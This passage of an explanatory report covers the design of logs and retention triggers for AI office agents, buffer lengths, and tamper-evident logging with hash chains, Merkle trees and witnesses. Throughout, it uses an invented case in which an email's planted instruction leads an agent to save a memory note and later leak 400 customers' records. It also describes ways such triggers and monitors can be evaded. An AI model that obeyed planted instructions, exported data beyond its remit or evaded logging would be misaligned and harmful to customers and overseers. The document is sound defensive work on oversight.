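Severe harm, permanent harm and the lack of any other record are reasons to keep more. High frequency and a lot of personal data are reasons to narrow the trigger, by tightening its condition or keeping less each time it fires. Combining the answers into a single score would hide this difference. A log shutdown is so rare, and its record contains so little personal data, that there is no good reason to narrow the trigger. Reading customers' letters is frequent and reveals a lot about them, so a trigger on reading alone would amount to keeping everything.

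The next table applies the tests to the office agent. The daily counts are invented, and the ratings are judgements, several of which another firm might reasonably disagree with. The firm records metadata for all 60,000 steps. The last column shows when it also keeps content, meaning the whole task's content unless the table specifies something narrower.

| Event | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Other record | Times a day | Personal data | When to keep content |
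|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to memory | High, often delayed | Yes, once found | None | 300 | Medium | Every time: the new text and the item it came from |
| Using a credential | Depends on its access | Depends on the action | The service that accepted it | 40,000 | Low | First use with a new service, or use outside its stated purpose (5 a day) |
| Starting a sub-agent | Medium | Yes | None inside the firm | 100 | Medium | If the sub-agent can pay or delete (5 a day) |
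| Installing a tool | High | Partly | Perhaps the marketplace | Under 1 | Low | Every time: code and instructions |
| Sending data out | High | No | The mail service | 1,500 | High | More than ten people's records to one address within a week (10 a day) |
| Spending money | Medium | Often | The payment company | 150 | Medium | Over €500, or no matching order (10 a day) |
| Changing permissions | High | Yes, but not what followed | Perhaps the service concerned | Under 1 | Low | Every time: old and new settings |
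| Disabling or altering the log | High | No | None, unless a copy exists elsewhere | Almost never | Low | Every time, written where the agent cannot reach |
| A blocked action | Low | Nothing to undo | None | 30 | Often high | If the agent tries another route (5 a day) |
| A person stops or corrects the agent | Varies | Varies | The employee's memory | 10 | Medium | Every time (10 a day) |
| An expected step does not happen | Varies | Often, if found soon | The person left waiting | 20 | Medium | When the deadline passes (20 a day) |
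| Reading a letter or customer record | Low on its own | No | The mail service or database | 10,000 | High | Never on its own |

Firms can most easily go wrong on the question about other records, by assuming those records cover more than they do. A payment company's records can show that a refund went out, to whom and when, so the firm's log need not duplicate those details, but the records cannot show which letter led the agent to pay. Outside records tend to cover the action and its authority, while the cause usually survives only in the firm's own log. The outside party may also delete its records before they are needed.

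If a firm kept the content of every task that uses a credential, it would record too much, because nearly every task uses one. PocketOS lost its database through a token meant for managing web domains. A condition that compares each action with the token's stated purpose would have caught the deletion and ignored routine use. But someone must write down that purpose when creating the token, in a form that software can compare with a request.

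### The office agent under these triggers

Ignoring rare events, and assuming that no task sets off two triggers, the firm would keep the full content of 65 tasks a day, or 11.7 MB at 180 kB a task. The 300 memory writes add two entries each, or 3.6 MB in total. The firm would therefore keep about 15 MB of content a day instead of 360 MB, and would keep no content from more than 1,600 of its 2,000 daily tasks.

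On day 1, the memory trigger would have preserved the planted instruction and the email it came from. On day 12, the 400 customer records would have set off the trigger on outgoing data, which would have preserved all 30 steps of the task. These 32 entries contain the core of the explanation. If, during the same period, the administrator had given the agent permission to write to any address, the log would also include that decision. This assumes that the firm still holds the entries on day 40.

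The memory trigger matters most here and is the hardest to get right. Tool calls can write directly into some agents' memory, so the trigger has to monitor the memory files as well as the runtime's command for saving a note. Once the agent has condensed its notes, the planted sentence may survive in different words, in a file that the agent appears to have written by itself. To keep the link to the email, the runtime would have to label each note with its origin and carry that label into every summary.

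Logging what the agent saves to memory also creates a privacy problem. If the agent saves a note about an employee's illness, the log holds a second copy, which remains even if the firm deletes the note from memory. The firm could reduce the problem by preventing the agent from saving such information, which would be good practice anyway.

### A harmful sequence of harmless steps

Suppose the planted instruction had told the agent to send the customer records one at a time, in 400 short replies to plausible enquiries. No single message would look unusual. The trigger in the table adds up the records sent to each address over a week, so it would fire at the eleventh record if they all went to the same address.

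A trigger on sequences has to add up outgoing messages, so the runtime must record each message's recipient, as an address or a code that stands for it, and how many people's records the message contains. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave the recipient out. The trigger therefore requires more detailed metadata about everyone, including customers whose messages never set it off.

An attacker can also stay below the threshold by taking one record a day, which makes seven a week, or by spreading 400 records across 400 addresses so that no address reaches eleven. The firm could lengthen the window, lower the threshold or combine addresses that seem related. Each change catches more leaks but also records more ordinary business, and eventually the firm keeps nearly everything again.

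A trigger based on where information comes from may work better than one based on counting. Pirch and colleagues suggest taint tracking, which labels untrusted material and follows it through the agent's work. A trigger could then fire whenever text from a stranger influences a message containing customer data, even if the message contains only one record. They regard taint tracking as useful only in combination with other protections. If an agent answers strangers' letters all day, the trigger might also fire so often that it filters out very little.

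### Something that should have happened

A trigger can detect an omission only if somebody has first defined what should happen and by when. If an agent promises a refund, for example, the promise starts a timer and the payment stops it. If the timer runs out, the log keeps the task in which the agent made the promise. This is what the European draft's "expected change" that does not occur means in practice.

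Sharif applies the same idea to the log itself. Each session should end with a closing entry. If an agent crashes without writing one, a monitoring system should detect the unfinished session and add an entry marking it as a failure. The system could also add an entry when nobody passes a complaint on to a manager, or when the agent skips a safety check.

The method covers only expectations that someone has put into a rule. An experienced employee might realize from a letter that the writer is in distress and phone them. If the agent sends a standard reply instead, no timer runs out, and the omission is discovered only when a person complains or reads the exchange. Random samples help because a reviewer can notice things that nobody thought to put in a rule.

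### When the agent refuses or the runtime blocks it

The runtime can detect when it refuses an action. Sharif's format requires a denial to be logged before the action could have run. An entry written only afterwards would not show that the check had stopped anything. The draft lists nine suggested reason codes, including a missing permission, a revoked agent and a match on a sanctions list.

A blocked action scores low on severity because it does no harm by itself, but it can be the best early evidence of an attack. If the mail tool rejects an address and the agent then tries to upload the same file to a website, the two attempts together are stronger evidence than either alone. Under the table's rules, the log therefore keeps content only when the agent tries another way to do the same thing, and otherwise keeps just the reason code.

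A refusal by the model is less visible. The model may write "I can't help with that" and call no tool, which makes the task hard to distinguish at runtime from any other conversation that ended with an answer. Software could search the text for refusals, but models tend to decline requests about illness, sex, crime and self-harm, which are also the subjects of people's most private questions. A log of refused requests could easily become the firm's most sensitive file. Counting refusals by broad category, without keeping the text, would be enough to show a sudden rise. The firm could keep the content when a user disputes a refusal, since wrongly turning down a genuine claim can also cause harm.

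### An agent that can avoid its own trigger

Some triggers depend on information that the agent supplies. Sharif's format has an optional risk score between 0 and 1, which is the agent's own assessment of the action. A trigger that keeps content whenever this score exceeds 0.8 can fail even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, because a model that misjudges the situation will probably misjudge the risk too. On day 12 the model took the planted note for a legitimate instruction, so it could well have given the export a low score.

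A condition based on a tool's name can miss an action because the agent may have several ways to do the same thing, such as sending a file with the mail tool, a web request or a typed command. Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious skill can even replace a trusted tool with its own version. Conditions that look for a fixed pattern also fail easily. One agent's security check detected a particular programming command only when its brackets closed on the same line, so it missed every other valid way to write the command.

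A sounder approach is to test for effects at a point the agent cannot control. The firm's mail server can count attachments regardless of which program created the message. A gateway that handles all payments can apply the €500 limit without relying on the model. Sharif recommends that a component independent of the agent write the log once an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity. The argument for this is that an independent component removes the incentive to leave anything out. It does so for the agent, but not necessarily for the firm, which usually runs the gateway too.

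Pirch and colleagues built a monitor of this kind to judge their attacks. It watched the operating system for events such as forbidden file writes, and it had to catch them immediately because the agent might undo the effects later. A monitor attached to one running program misses what happens in any new program that the first one starts, so they had to extend theirs to all such programs, including those running in separate containers. A trigger that covers an agent but not its sub-agents would likewise miss what happens in the tasks it delegates to them, even if the agent isn't malicious.

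Outsiders can also exploit triggers by setting them off on purpose. Anyone who can email the office agent could send thousands of messages that lead it to save notes, and the firm would store thousands of messages it did not need. A daily limit on preserved tasks would protect storage and privacy, but an attacker could use up the limit and then steal data later that day, when no more tasks would be preserved. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft requires providers to specify what happens when the log's memory overflows. The firm should reserve separate space for rare and serious events, such as a permission change or a log shutdown, so that incoming messages cannot fill it.

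## Recording around a trigger, and what it misses

A trigger can save records of what happened before it fired only if those records still exist. The firm therefore has to record everything, keep it for a while, and then discard most of it. It can do this with a *rolling buffer*, short-term storage that overwrites its oldest contents unless a trigger preserves them. How much evidence survives depends on the length of the buffer and how soon software or a person notices that the evidence matters.

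### How buffered content becomes a lasting record

The office agent's runtime labels the content of every step with the task's identifier and writes it to the buffer. If the buffer holds seven days of content, this Monday's letters overwrite last Monday's.

Suppose an email with 400 customer records attached sets off the trigger on outgoing data. The logging software marks the task's content so that the buffer can't overwrite it, and keeps marking new content until the task ends. It also marks the content of any earlier task whose notes the agent read. It then copies the marked content to a separate store with its own deletion date.

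Other systems hold matching records, so the software sends them the task's identifier and asks them to set those records aside. The request has to arrive before the records are deleted from those systems' buffers. If another company hosts a sub-agent and keeps its content for two days, a request on the third day comes too late. The firm will know what the sub-agent sent back but not how it produced that result. The other company may also have no duty to respond unless the contract requires it.

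An employee should be able to start the same process by hand, because the buffer keeps overwriting while the firm works out whether a customer's complaint is justified.

### Twenty seconds before a crash

Event data recorders in cars have worked this way for years. They hold recent readings, such as speed and braking, in temporary memory that they constantly overwrite. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2011), calls this "capture" and uses "record" only for saving the readings permanently. The recorder saves the readings, but no sound or video, when the car's velocity changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or when an airbag goes off, whichever happens first.

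Under the original rule, recorders saved the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to find out whether that was enough. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) describes the resulting study by researchers at Virginia Tech. They first examined data from real crashes and found that the recorders had missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 64% of intersection crashes, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road.

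The researchers could not use the crash recorders to determine how much longer the window should be, because most had saved nothing from earlier than five seconds before the crash. They instead used studies that had collected data on millions of ordinary trips, and calculated that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions before the crash in 90% of cases. If intersections were excluded, 12.3 seconds would be enough.

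NHTSA therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or 201 readings of each measurement instead of 11. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) keeps those figures but gives carmakers more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. A crash can cut the car's power before the recorder has saved the longer window, so the device may need a larger energy reserve. Similarly, if an agent's buffer sits in the runtime's own memory, it may disappear when the runtime crashes.

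SAE International, an engineering association, objected to the longer window, telling NHTSA that the extra seconds would almost always show normal driving. The carmakers' association warned that the added time would capture a lot of driver behaviour unrelated to the cause of the crash. NHTSA replied that recorders overwrite their data unless there is a crash, and that a 2015 law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee.

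Other commenters worried that a car hitting a pedestrian might not slow down enough to reach the trigger threshold, so the recorder might save nothing. NHTSA declined to change the threshold because the subject was outside this rule's scope. The threshold measures what happens to the car, so it is a poor detector of harm to people outside. An agent's triggers could have the same bias if a firm chose them mainly to catch its own losses.

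### Hindsight

A large online service may pass one request through dozens of programs on different machines. Engineers can trace the request by its identifier, but collecting full details of every request takes a lot of computing resources. Some systems record only a small random share of requests, chosen at the start, and so miss most rare failures. Others send everything to a central collector that selects what to keep afterwards, but the volume of data can overwhelm it.

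*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative called retroactive sampling. In its system, Hindsight, each machine writes detailed records to its own memory and sends nothing. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger. Each request leaves "breadcrumbs" on every machine it visits, pointing to the machines it visited before and after. A coordinator follows these and has each machine save its part of the record. In tests, this took less than a tenth of a second, even under heavy overload.

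*The Benefit of Hindsight* tested the system on 93 connected services modelled on data from the Chinese company Alibaba, with problem cases making up 1% of requests. The table shows its reported results.

| Method | Problem cases captured in full | Highest network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of requests | About 1% | 1.4 MB/s |
| Collect everything, then choose | Nearly 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s |
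| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | 2.6 MB/s |

Hindsight also reduced the number of requests the services could handle by less than 3.5%. The researchers decided which requests were problem cases and had the software fire the trigger for each of them, so the 99–100% capture rate shows that records survive once a trigger has fired, but not how often a trigger would recognise a real problem.

They also tested triggers that fire late. With a 100 MB buffer on each machine, Hindsight captured more than 90% of cases when the trigger fired up to three seconds late, but under 20% when it fired 6.4 seconds late. The drop is steep because records of the same age leave the buffer at about the same time. The default 1 GB buffer holds roughly the last minute of records.

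In another experiment, ten slow requests blocked a queue, and an ordinary request stuck behind them set off the trigger. The researchers had configured Hindsight to save the ten previous requests as well, so it also captured the cause of the delay. In the office leak, the cause came eleven days and about 22,000 tasks before the symptom, so saving the previous ten tasks would not capture it.

The researchers also built a faulty trigger that fired on half of all requests. Hindsight still captured almost all the cases for two rarer triggers, because it gives each trigger a share of the capacity. This is a good defense against an outsider who floods the office agent with messages that set off one trigger to crowd out the others.

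The method has spread a little since then. VictoriaMetrics (2026), which sells monitoring software, presented retroactive sampling for OpenTelemetry at a conference. But in an earlier draft, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022) limit the method to problems that software can observe and whose effects appear soon after their causes. They add that the shortest buffer on any machine involved limits the whole record.

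### The argument for keeping content only on a trigger

Supporters of triggered recording can argue that an organisation should keep content beyond a short buffer only when a trigger fires, because investigators never need most content records and software can recognise the ones they will need before the buffer overwrites them. They can add that keeping less content reduces the harm if the log leaks or if someone uses it to watch people.

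In the office example, 60 entries out of 2.4 million hold the core of the explanation, but the ordinary records can also be useful. To judge whether the agent behaved oddly on day 12, an investigator has to know how it usually handles such requests. A customer who disputes a refund six weeks later needs one particular record, even if it looked routine at the time.

Random sampling provides records for comparison but does little for the customer. To help the customer, the firm would need to trigger recording on decisions people tend to dispute, such as a refused refund, or keep the buffer for longer than people usually take to complain.

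The weakest part of the argument is the claim that software can recognise the important records in time. The planted instruction caused no symptom for eleven days, a very long time by Hindsight's standards. One reply is that a trigger can fire on the few kinds of action that serious harm often involves, such as writing to memory, moving money or sending data out, without having to recognise the harm itself.

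That works for the leak, but it works badly when the harm comes from what the agent writes. Suppose the agent wrongly tells a customer that a warranty has expired. It reads one record, spends no money and sends a polite email, so probably none of the firm's triggers would fire. The customer may never discover the mistake and so never complain.

It is also unclear how much harm a smaller log prevents. A thief who copies the buffer still gets everyone's content that it holds. The triggered store may be more sensitive per page, since it collects disputes and failures. If the original letters stay in the firm's mailbox for years, deleting the log's copies may achieve little.

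Still, a thief who copies a seven-day buffer gets 14,000 tasks, compared with 120,000 from a sixty-day one. An agent's log also combines things the firm otherwise stores separately, such as a letter, the sender's customer record and the model's comments on both. It can preserve letters that the firm has deleted everywhere else. And a manager who wanted to read everything an employee had asked the agent could go back only a week instead of two months. So keeping less reduces the harm, but how much depends heavily on how well the firm protects and deletes its other copies.

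### The argument for complete logs

Ezell and colleagues, who favour complete logs, would keep them for a default period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. Even without a reported incident, they would allow longer periods for risky uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or agents that can buy things through a user's account.

One reason is that an investigator who reruns the leak without the planted note needs all of the model's original input, including parts that no trigger would have marked as important.

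Complete logs also help with dangers that nobody knew about at the time. Suppose that in June researchers publish a new way of hiding instructions in emails. A firm that keeps sixty days of content can check whether anyone used it in May, but a trigger added in June can't recover May's emails. CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges that logging needs often emerge only after deployment.

The history of car recorders also supports keeping some untriggered logs. NHTSA could choose a better recording window only because other researchers had recorded driving without waiting for a crash. If every agent log were triggered, nobody could find out what the triggers missed.

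Finally, keeping too little seems a worse mistake than keeping too much, because a firm can delete extra logs later but can't recover what it didn't keep. This is a strong argument for keeping more, though a firm also can't take back a log that has leaked. Ezell and colleagues accept that retention has to balance investigators' needs against privacy and storage costs. They suggest that incident reports could contain redacted logs, with the fuller version available to investigators.

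The two positions are close in practice. A complete log that is deleted after a default period is a rolling buffer in which a person's decision triggers preservation. Some AI providers already use this arrangement. The positions differ mainly on how long the buffer should be and how far the firm can rely on software to decide what to preserve.

### Recording every trade

US financial markets are a large-scale example of recording without triggers. On 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation, partly because exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different forms. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required the exchanges to set up the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers now report to it every order in US-listed shares and options, along with each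 later change, cancellation and trade. Regulators can therefore look for patterns that nobody had thought of when the trades took place.

The original plan also called for detailed information about the customer behind each order, but the SEC has since cut much of this. In 2020 it allowed firms to leave out social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the requirement to report names, addresses and years of birth for most individuals. A code still links each person's orders across brokers, and regulators can ask a broker who a code stands for.

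The SEC kept the complete sequence of events while removing most of the direct identifiers. This was possible because each order consists of fixed fields, such as a price, a quantity and a time. An agent's metadata records are similar, and a firm could replace the names in them with codes. The agent's content records are much harder to strip of identifiers. A letter about an illness may identify the writer in any sentence, and removing every clue could also remove the words that misled the agent.

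### Three buffers on day 40

When the firm learns of the leak on day 40, the task that sent the records is 28 days old and the planted email is 39 days old. The only active trigger, the memory-write trigger, keeps the new note and the email it came from for ninety days. The next table shows what content remains.

| Buffer | Content when full | Without the memory trigger | With the memory trigger |
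|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14,000 tasks, 2.5 GB | Neither | The planted note and email |
| 30 days | 60,000 tasks, 10.8 GB | The leak | The leak, planted note and email |
| 60 days | 120,000 tasks, 21.6 GB | Both tasks in full | Both tasks in full |

The memory trigger records 3.6 MB a day, or 324 MB over ninety days, which is less than the full content of a single day. With a seven-day buffer, however, it saves the instruction but not the task that carried it out.

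The trigger on outgoing data would save that task on day 12. If it also follows links between tasks, it can save the planted email too, provided the buffer reaches back at least 11 days. A 30-day buffer would therefore be long enough, but a 7-day buffer would not. An automatic trigger shortens the time the buffer has to cover from 39 days, counted back from when a person noticed, to 11 days, counted back from the leak.

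### The chance that evidence survives

The leak is only one case. In general, the survival of a record depends on four quantities:

- *r*, the triggers' recall, which is the share of needed records that they preserve in time
- *B*, the length of the buffer in days
- *d*, the number of days for which the firm keeps content that a trigger has preserved
- *D*, the detection delay, which is the number of days before a person realises that the record matters and preserves it

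Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that *D* is at most *x* days. If *d* is at least as long as *B*, and the triggers work equally well whatever the delay, the chance that a record survives is

*P* = *r* × *F*(*d*) + (1 − *r*) × *F*(*B*)

The *F*(*d*) term covers records that a trigger preserved and somebody requests before their deletion date. The *F*(*B*) term covers records that the triggers missed but a person saves from the buffer.

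If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, *F*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/30). Half of all incidents come to light within three weeks, and one in twenty takes longer than ninety days. With a recall of 80%, a thirty-day buffer and triggered content kept for ninety days, *P* = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.63, or about 89%. These inputs are invented, and a firm would have to use its own.

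Incidents like the office leak are harder because the investigator needs two records, one eleven days older than the other. The next table gives the chance that both survive, counting the delay from the day of the leak. It assumes that the memory trigger catches 90% of planted instructions and the outgoing-data trigger catches 80% of leaks. The two triggers work independently, and each saves only its own record.

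| Buffer | No triggers | Memory trigger | Memory and outgoing-data triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0% | 19% | 71% |
| 30 days | 47% | 62% | 83% |
| 60 days | 80% | 86% | 90% |

On these assumptions, a seven-day buffer with two good triggers does better than thirty days of complete logs, but worse than sixty. A thirty-day buffer with both triggers slightly beats sixty days of complete logs while storing about half as much content. That advantage depends on good triggers. If each trigger catches only half of its cases, the figure for the thirty-day buffer falls from 83% to 62%.

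The true figures are probably lower, especially for short buffers, because people are likely to be slow to notice an attack subtle enough to avoid the triggers. The formula treats avoiding the triggers and the time people take to notice as unrelated.

With a thirty-day buffer, faster detection can help slightly more than adding both triggers. If the firm cut its average detection delay from thirty days to ten, the buffer alone would keep both records 85% of the time instead of 47%. The firm wouldn't have to store any more of its customers' letters, but people or software would have to examine more of them as they passed through.

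### Metadata always, content on a trigger

In the most promising compromise, the firm keeps metadata on every step and holds the content in a rolling buffer, which overwrites it unless a trigger or a person saves it. At an assumed 0.5 kB an entry, the metadata comes to 30 MB a day, or about 11 GB a year.

Suppose no trigger had fired and someone discovered the leak only on day 200. The content would be gone under any of the three buffers. The metadata could still show that on day 12 the agent had sent 400 people's records to an address it had never used before, after reading a note it had written on day 1. That would be enough to establish the leak and to ask the mail service for its own record of the message. The metadata wouldn't show what the note said or why the model followed it.

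This design therefore protects evidence about what happened better than evidence about why. That may be acceptable for a mistaken refund, because the firm can repay the money without knowing exactly how the model went wrong. It is less acceptable when the failure could recur at thousands of other firms using the same agent. Developers need the content in such cases, which is a good reason to set the triggers for new or severe types of failure generously.

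A year of metadata could also reveal private details, such as which employee used the agent late at night or how often a customer wrote to the complaints department. The metadata needs its own deletion date, especially because European courts have objected to blanket retention of communications metadata.

Metadata also lets the firm measure how well its triggers detect incidents. When a complaint or an audit reveals an incident, the firm can check whether a trigger had fired at the time. If one had fired in seven out of ten incidents, recall is perhaps 70%. This estimate is probably too high, because it excludes undiscovered incidents, and the triggers may have missed most of those. Reading a random sample of tasks would correct some of the error.

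The advice of Ezell and colleagues is most convincing for a new agent, which has no such history. The firm could start with a sixty-day buffer, compare the incidents it finds with the triggers that fired, and shorten the buffer once it knows which triggers work. It should decide before launch when this trial period ends, since otherwise the sixty days could easily become permanent without anyone showing that the firm needs them. Agents that handle large payments might keep the longer buffer for good. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft gives the example of logging more frequently during a cyberattack, and a firm could extend its buffer at such times too.

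## How a log is made to reveal tampering

After keeping the right entries, the firm still has to convince other people that nobody changed them. By day 40 it has a motive to change them, since an entry showing that an administrator let the agent write to any address could be expensive in court.

People often confuse four properties of a log. A *tamper-resistant* log is hard to change, for instance because few people can reach the machine that stores it. A *tamper-evident* log only reveals changes. A log is *complete* if it holds every event it should, and *truthful* if its entries match what happened.

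A log can have some of these properties without the others. Hashing protects an entry only once it has been hashed, so if the runtime had recorded on day 12 that it sent a routine reply to a customer, a tamper-evident log would have preserved that false entry. If the runtime had recorded nothing, the log would still have passed every check and contained no sign of the leak.

The right defence depends on who might alter the log. The agent might alter it without intending to deceive, because an outsider's message can lead it to overwrite a file. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming messages, so an attacker who subverts one may get past the other. Keeping the log somewhere the agent's account cannot write to prevents most of this tampering.

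An intruder is harder to stop, but usually gains control of the machine only after some entries have been written, and those entries are genuine and worth sealing. The firm itself is the hardest case because it controls the machines, the keys and the staff the whole time. A seal that only the firm holds can't prove that the firm left the log unaltered.

### Hash chains

Laboratories used to date their work in notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages, because nobody could remove or insert a page without leaving signs. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for something equivalent for digital files, which anyone can edit without a trace. Their answer was to link each record to the one before it. In its simplest form, if *e*ᵢ is the entry at position *i* and *H* is a hash function, the log stores

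*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Changing entry 5 changes *h*₅, which changes *h*₆ and every later hash. Someone who has kept only the latest hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

Haber and Stornetta described a time-stamping service with many clients. The service gave each client a numbered certificate containing details of the previous request, then told the client who made the next one. Anyone who doubted a certificate could ask that next client for theirs, then the client after that, and so on for as long as they wished. The service couldn't insert a back-dated document because later clients already held certificates that left it out. The only remaining way to cheat was to prepare a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

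A firm that keeps its own log has no such clients, so it can fake a chain with little computation. To alter the entry for the leak on day 40, it would have to recompute the hashes of about 1.7 million later entries. Sharif reports that preparing and hashing one record takes about 0.11 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, so recomputing them all would take roughly three minutes.

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey deal with the intruder by using a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a message authentication code, a fingerprint that nobody can produce without the key. It then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. Hashes cannot be reversed, so an intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds the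 key for entry 1,001 but cannot recover the earlier ones. Schneier and Kelsey also published the method in a journal, as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

This intruder can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the tampering the next time it is in contact with the logging machine. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the intruder controls what the machine logs after the takeover, and that no cryptography can prevent deletion. The method also assumes that the logging machine destroys its old keys, so it gives little protection against a firm that secretly kept the first one.

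They add that the problem disappears if the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Few machines could do that in the 1990s, but an office agent is nearly always online. The drawback now is privacy, since the trusted machine would receive everybody's letters. Sending only a 32-byte hash of each entry avoids this and amounts to about 2 MB a day.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check because an auditor has to process everything between the two points they want to connect. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) estimates that proving one entry's place in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB with a classic chain. Their prototype did it with 3 KB by using a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value, the root, changes if any entry beneath it changes.

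Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for essentially the same tree. The hash of an entry *d* is *H*(0, *d*), and the hash of a pair is *H*(1, left, right). The 0 and the 1 keep anyone from passing off a hash inside the tree as an entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the total, and the right branch takes the rest. A log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, looks like this:

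```
                     R8
               /            \
          h0123              h4567
          /    \             /    \
       h01      h23       h45      h67
       / \      / \       / \      / \
     h0   h1  h2   h3   h4   h5  h6   h7
```

Suppose entry 5 records the email that leaked the customer records. The firm's insurer holds the root R8 and a copy of entry 5, and wants to know whether the entry really is in the log. The firm supplies an *inclusion proof*, which here consists of h4, h67 and h0123. The insurer then calculates:

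1. h5, from entry 5
2. h45, from h4 and h5
3. h4567, from h45 and h67
4. the root, from h0123 and h4567

If the result equals R8, the log contains entry 5 in that position and with exactly that wording. To pass off a different entry, the firm would have to find a second input with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do. The insurer sees three hashes but none of the other entries.

A *consistency proof* shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Say an auditor wrote down the root R6 when the log had six entries. Under the rule for incomplete trees, R6 is the hash of h0123 and h45. The firm now supplies h0123, h45 and h67. The auditor first combines h0123 with h45 and checks that the result is R6. The auditor then combines h45 with h67 to get h4567, and h0123 with h4567 to get R8. Both roots were computed from h0123 and h45, so the first six entries must be identical in both logs.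 The auditor can discard R6 and keep R8 for the next check.

These proofs stay short because doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. The office agent's 60,000 entries a day fit in a tree with room for 65,536 (2¹⁶), so an inclusion proof has at most 16 hashes, which take up 512 bytes at 32 bytes each. By day 40 the log holds 2.4 million entries, and an inclusion proof has at most 22 hashes. A consistency proof can have one more. Speed is not an obstacle either, since the office agent writes fewer than one entry a second and Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

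Crosby and Wallach point out that a log is tamper-evident only if someone examines it, and that a logger who knows nobody will audit a particular entry can alter it without being caught. Their design assumes at least one incorruptible auditor, a role many firms would have to create, and it requires whoever submits an event to send the tree's new root to auditors immediately.

### When the firm holds the only copy

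If nobody outside the firm has a copy of any root, the firm can rebuild the whole tree as easily as the chain. It can also keep two versions, perhaps one for the regulator that omits the administrator's change to the agent's permissions and one for the insurer that includes it. Both would pass every check, because each is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can evade their audits this way, and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless some further mechanism prevents this.

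An outside *timestamp* is the cheapest remedy. The firm sends a root to a time-stamping authority, which signs it together with the date and never sees the entries. If the firm learns of a leak on day 40 and rewrites the entries for day 12, the new root will lack a stamp from day 12. This works well against a cover-up devised after the fact but less well against planned deceit, because a firm that kept two logs from the start could have both stamped.

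*Witnesses*, independent parties that countersign a log's state, guard against two conflicting versions of the log. Before signing a new root, a witness asks for a consistency proof from the last root it signed, so an honest witness will never sign both branches of a split history. Suppose there are five witnesses and the regulator accepts only roots that at least three have signed. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Witnesses see only hashes, so they cannot judge whether an entry is true.

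The firm shouldn't be free to choose witnesses who would collude with it. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, the document's hash determines which clients must sign. If one client in ten is dishonest and each document needs ten signatures, a forger would have to try about ten billion versions of a document before the hash selected only dishonest clients.

Publishing the root has a similar effect. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed combining many users' hashes into one tree each day and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. Schneier and Kelsey suggested a more private arrangement, in which machines regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. The firm and its mail service could exchange hashes this way without showing each other any letters.

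All of these methods can prove that an entry is missing, but none can recover it. *Write-once storage* makes recovery possible because data can be added to it but not changed or deleted. Schneier and Kelsey's examples are writable CDs and paper printouts. Sharif recommends keeping a second, append-only copy of the log, controlled by someone other than the agent's operator, and comparing it with the working copy hourly or daily. Who controls the storage matters more than the technology, because an administrator may be able to replace an ordinary disk even if software enforces write-once rules on it.

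| Measure | Rewriting after the event | Two versions from the start | Deleted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain or tree that only the firm holds | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected if the firm rebuilds the hashes |
| Outside timestamps | Detected | Undetected if the firm stamps both | Detected, but lost |
| Witnesses | Detected | Detected unless enough witnesses collude | Detected, but lost |
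| Write-once store run by an outsider | Detected by comparison | Detected if everyone uses the same store | Recoverable |

A sensible minimum for the office firm would be to have an outside service timestamp the log every few minutes and to keep a second copy where the agent cannot reach it. Witnesses are worth adding when several parties who distrust each other will rely on the log. Write-once storage is awkward for content records, because data protection law may later require the firm to delete them.

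### If a signature scheme breaks

Timestamps and witness statements are digital signatures, and a signature scheme can fail. Bayer and colleagues mention leaked private keys, faster computers and better mathematical methods as possible causes. The cryptographic findings of late 2026 make such failures a practical concern for anyone who needs a log to remain reliable for years.

Someone who could forge signatures could make a false entry look as if the runtime had signed it, fake a witness's approval of a root the witness never saw, or issue a backdated timestamp. They still couldn't change an entry beneath a root that an auditor has already copied down, because that protection comes from the hash function. Haber and Stornetta note that the linking in their scheme fixes the order of events without relying on signatures. Their later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping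 to Support Trust Management*, gives its two requirements as one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values, so a root printed in an old newspaper would remain good evidence.

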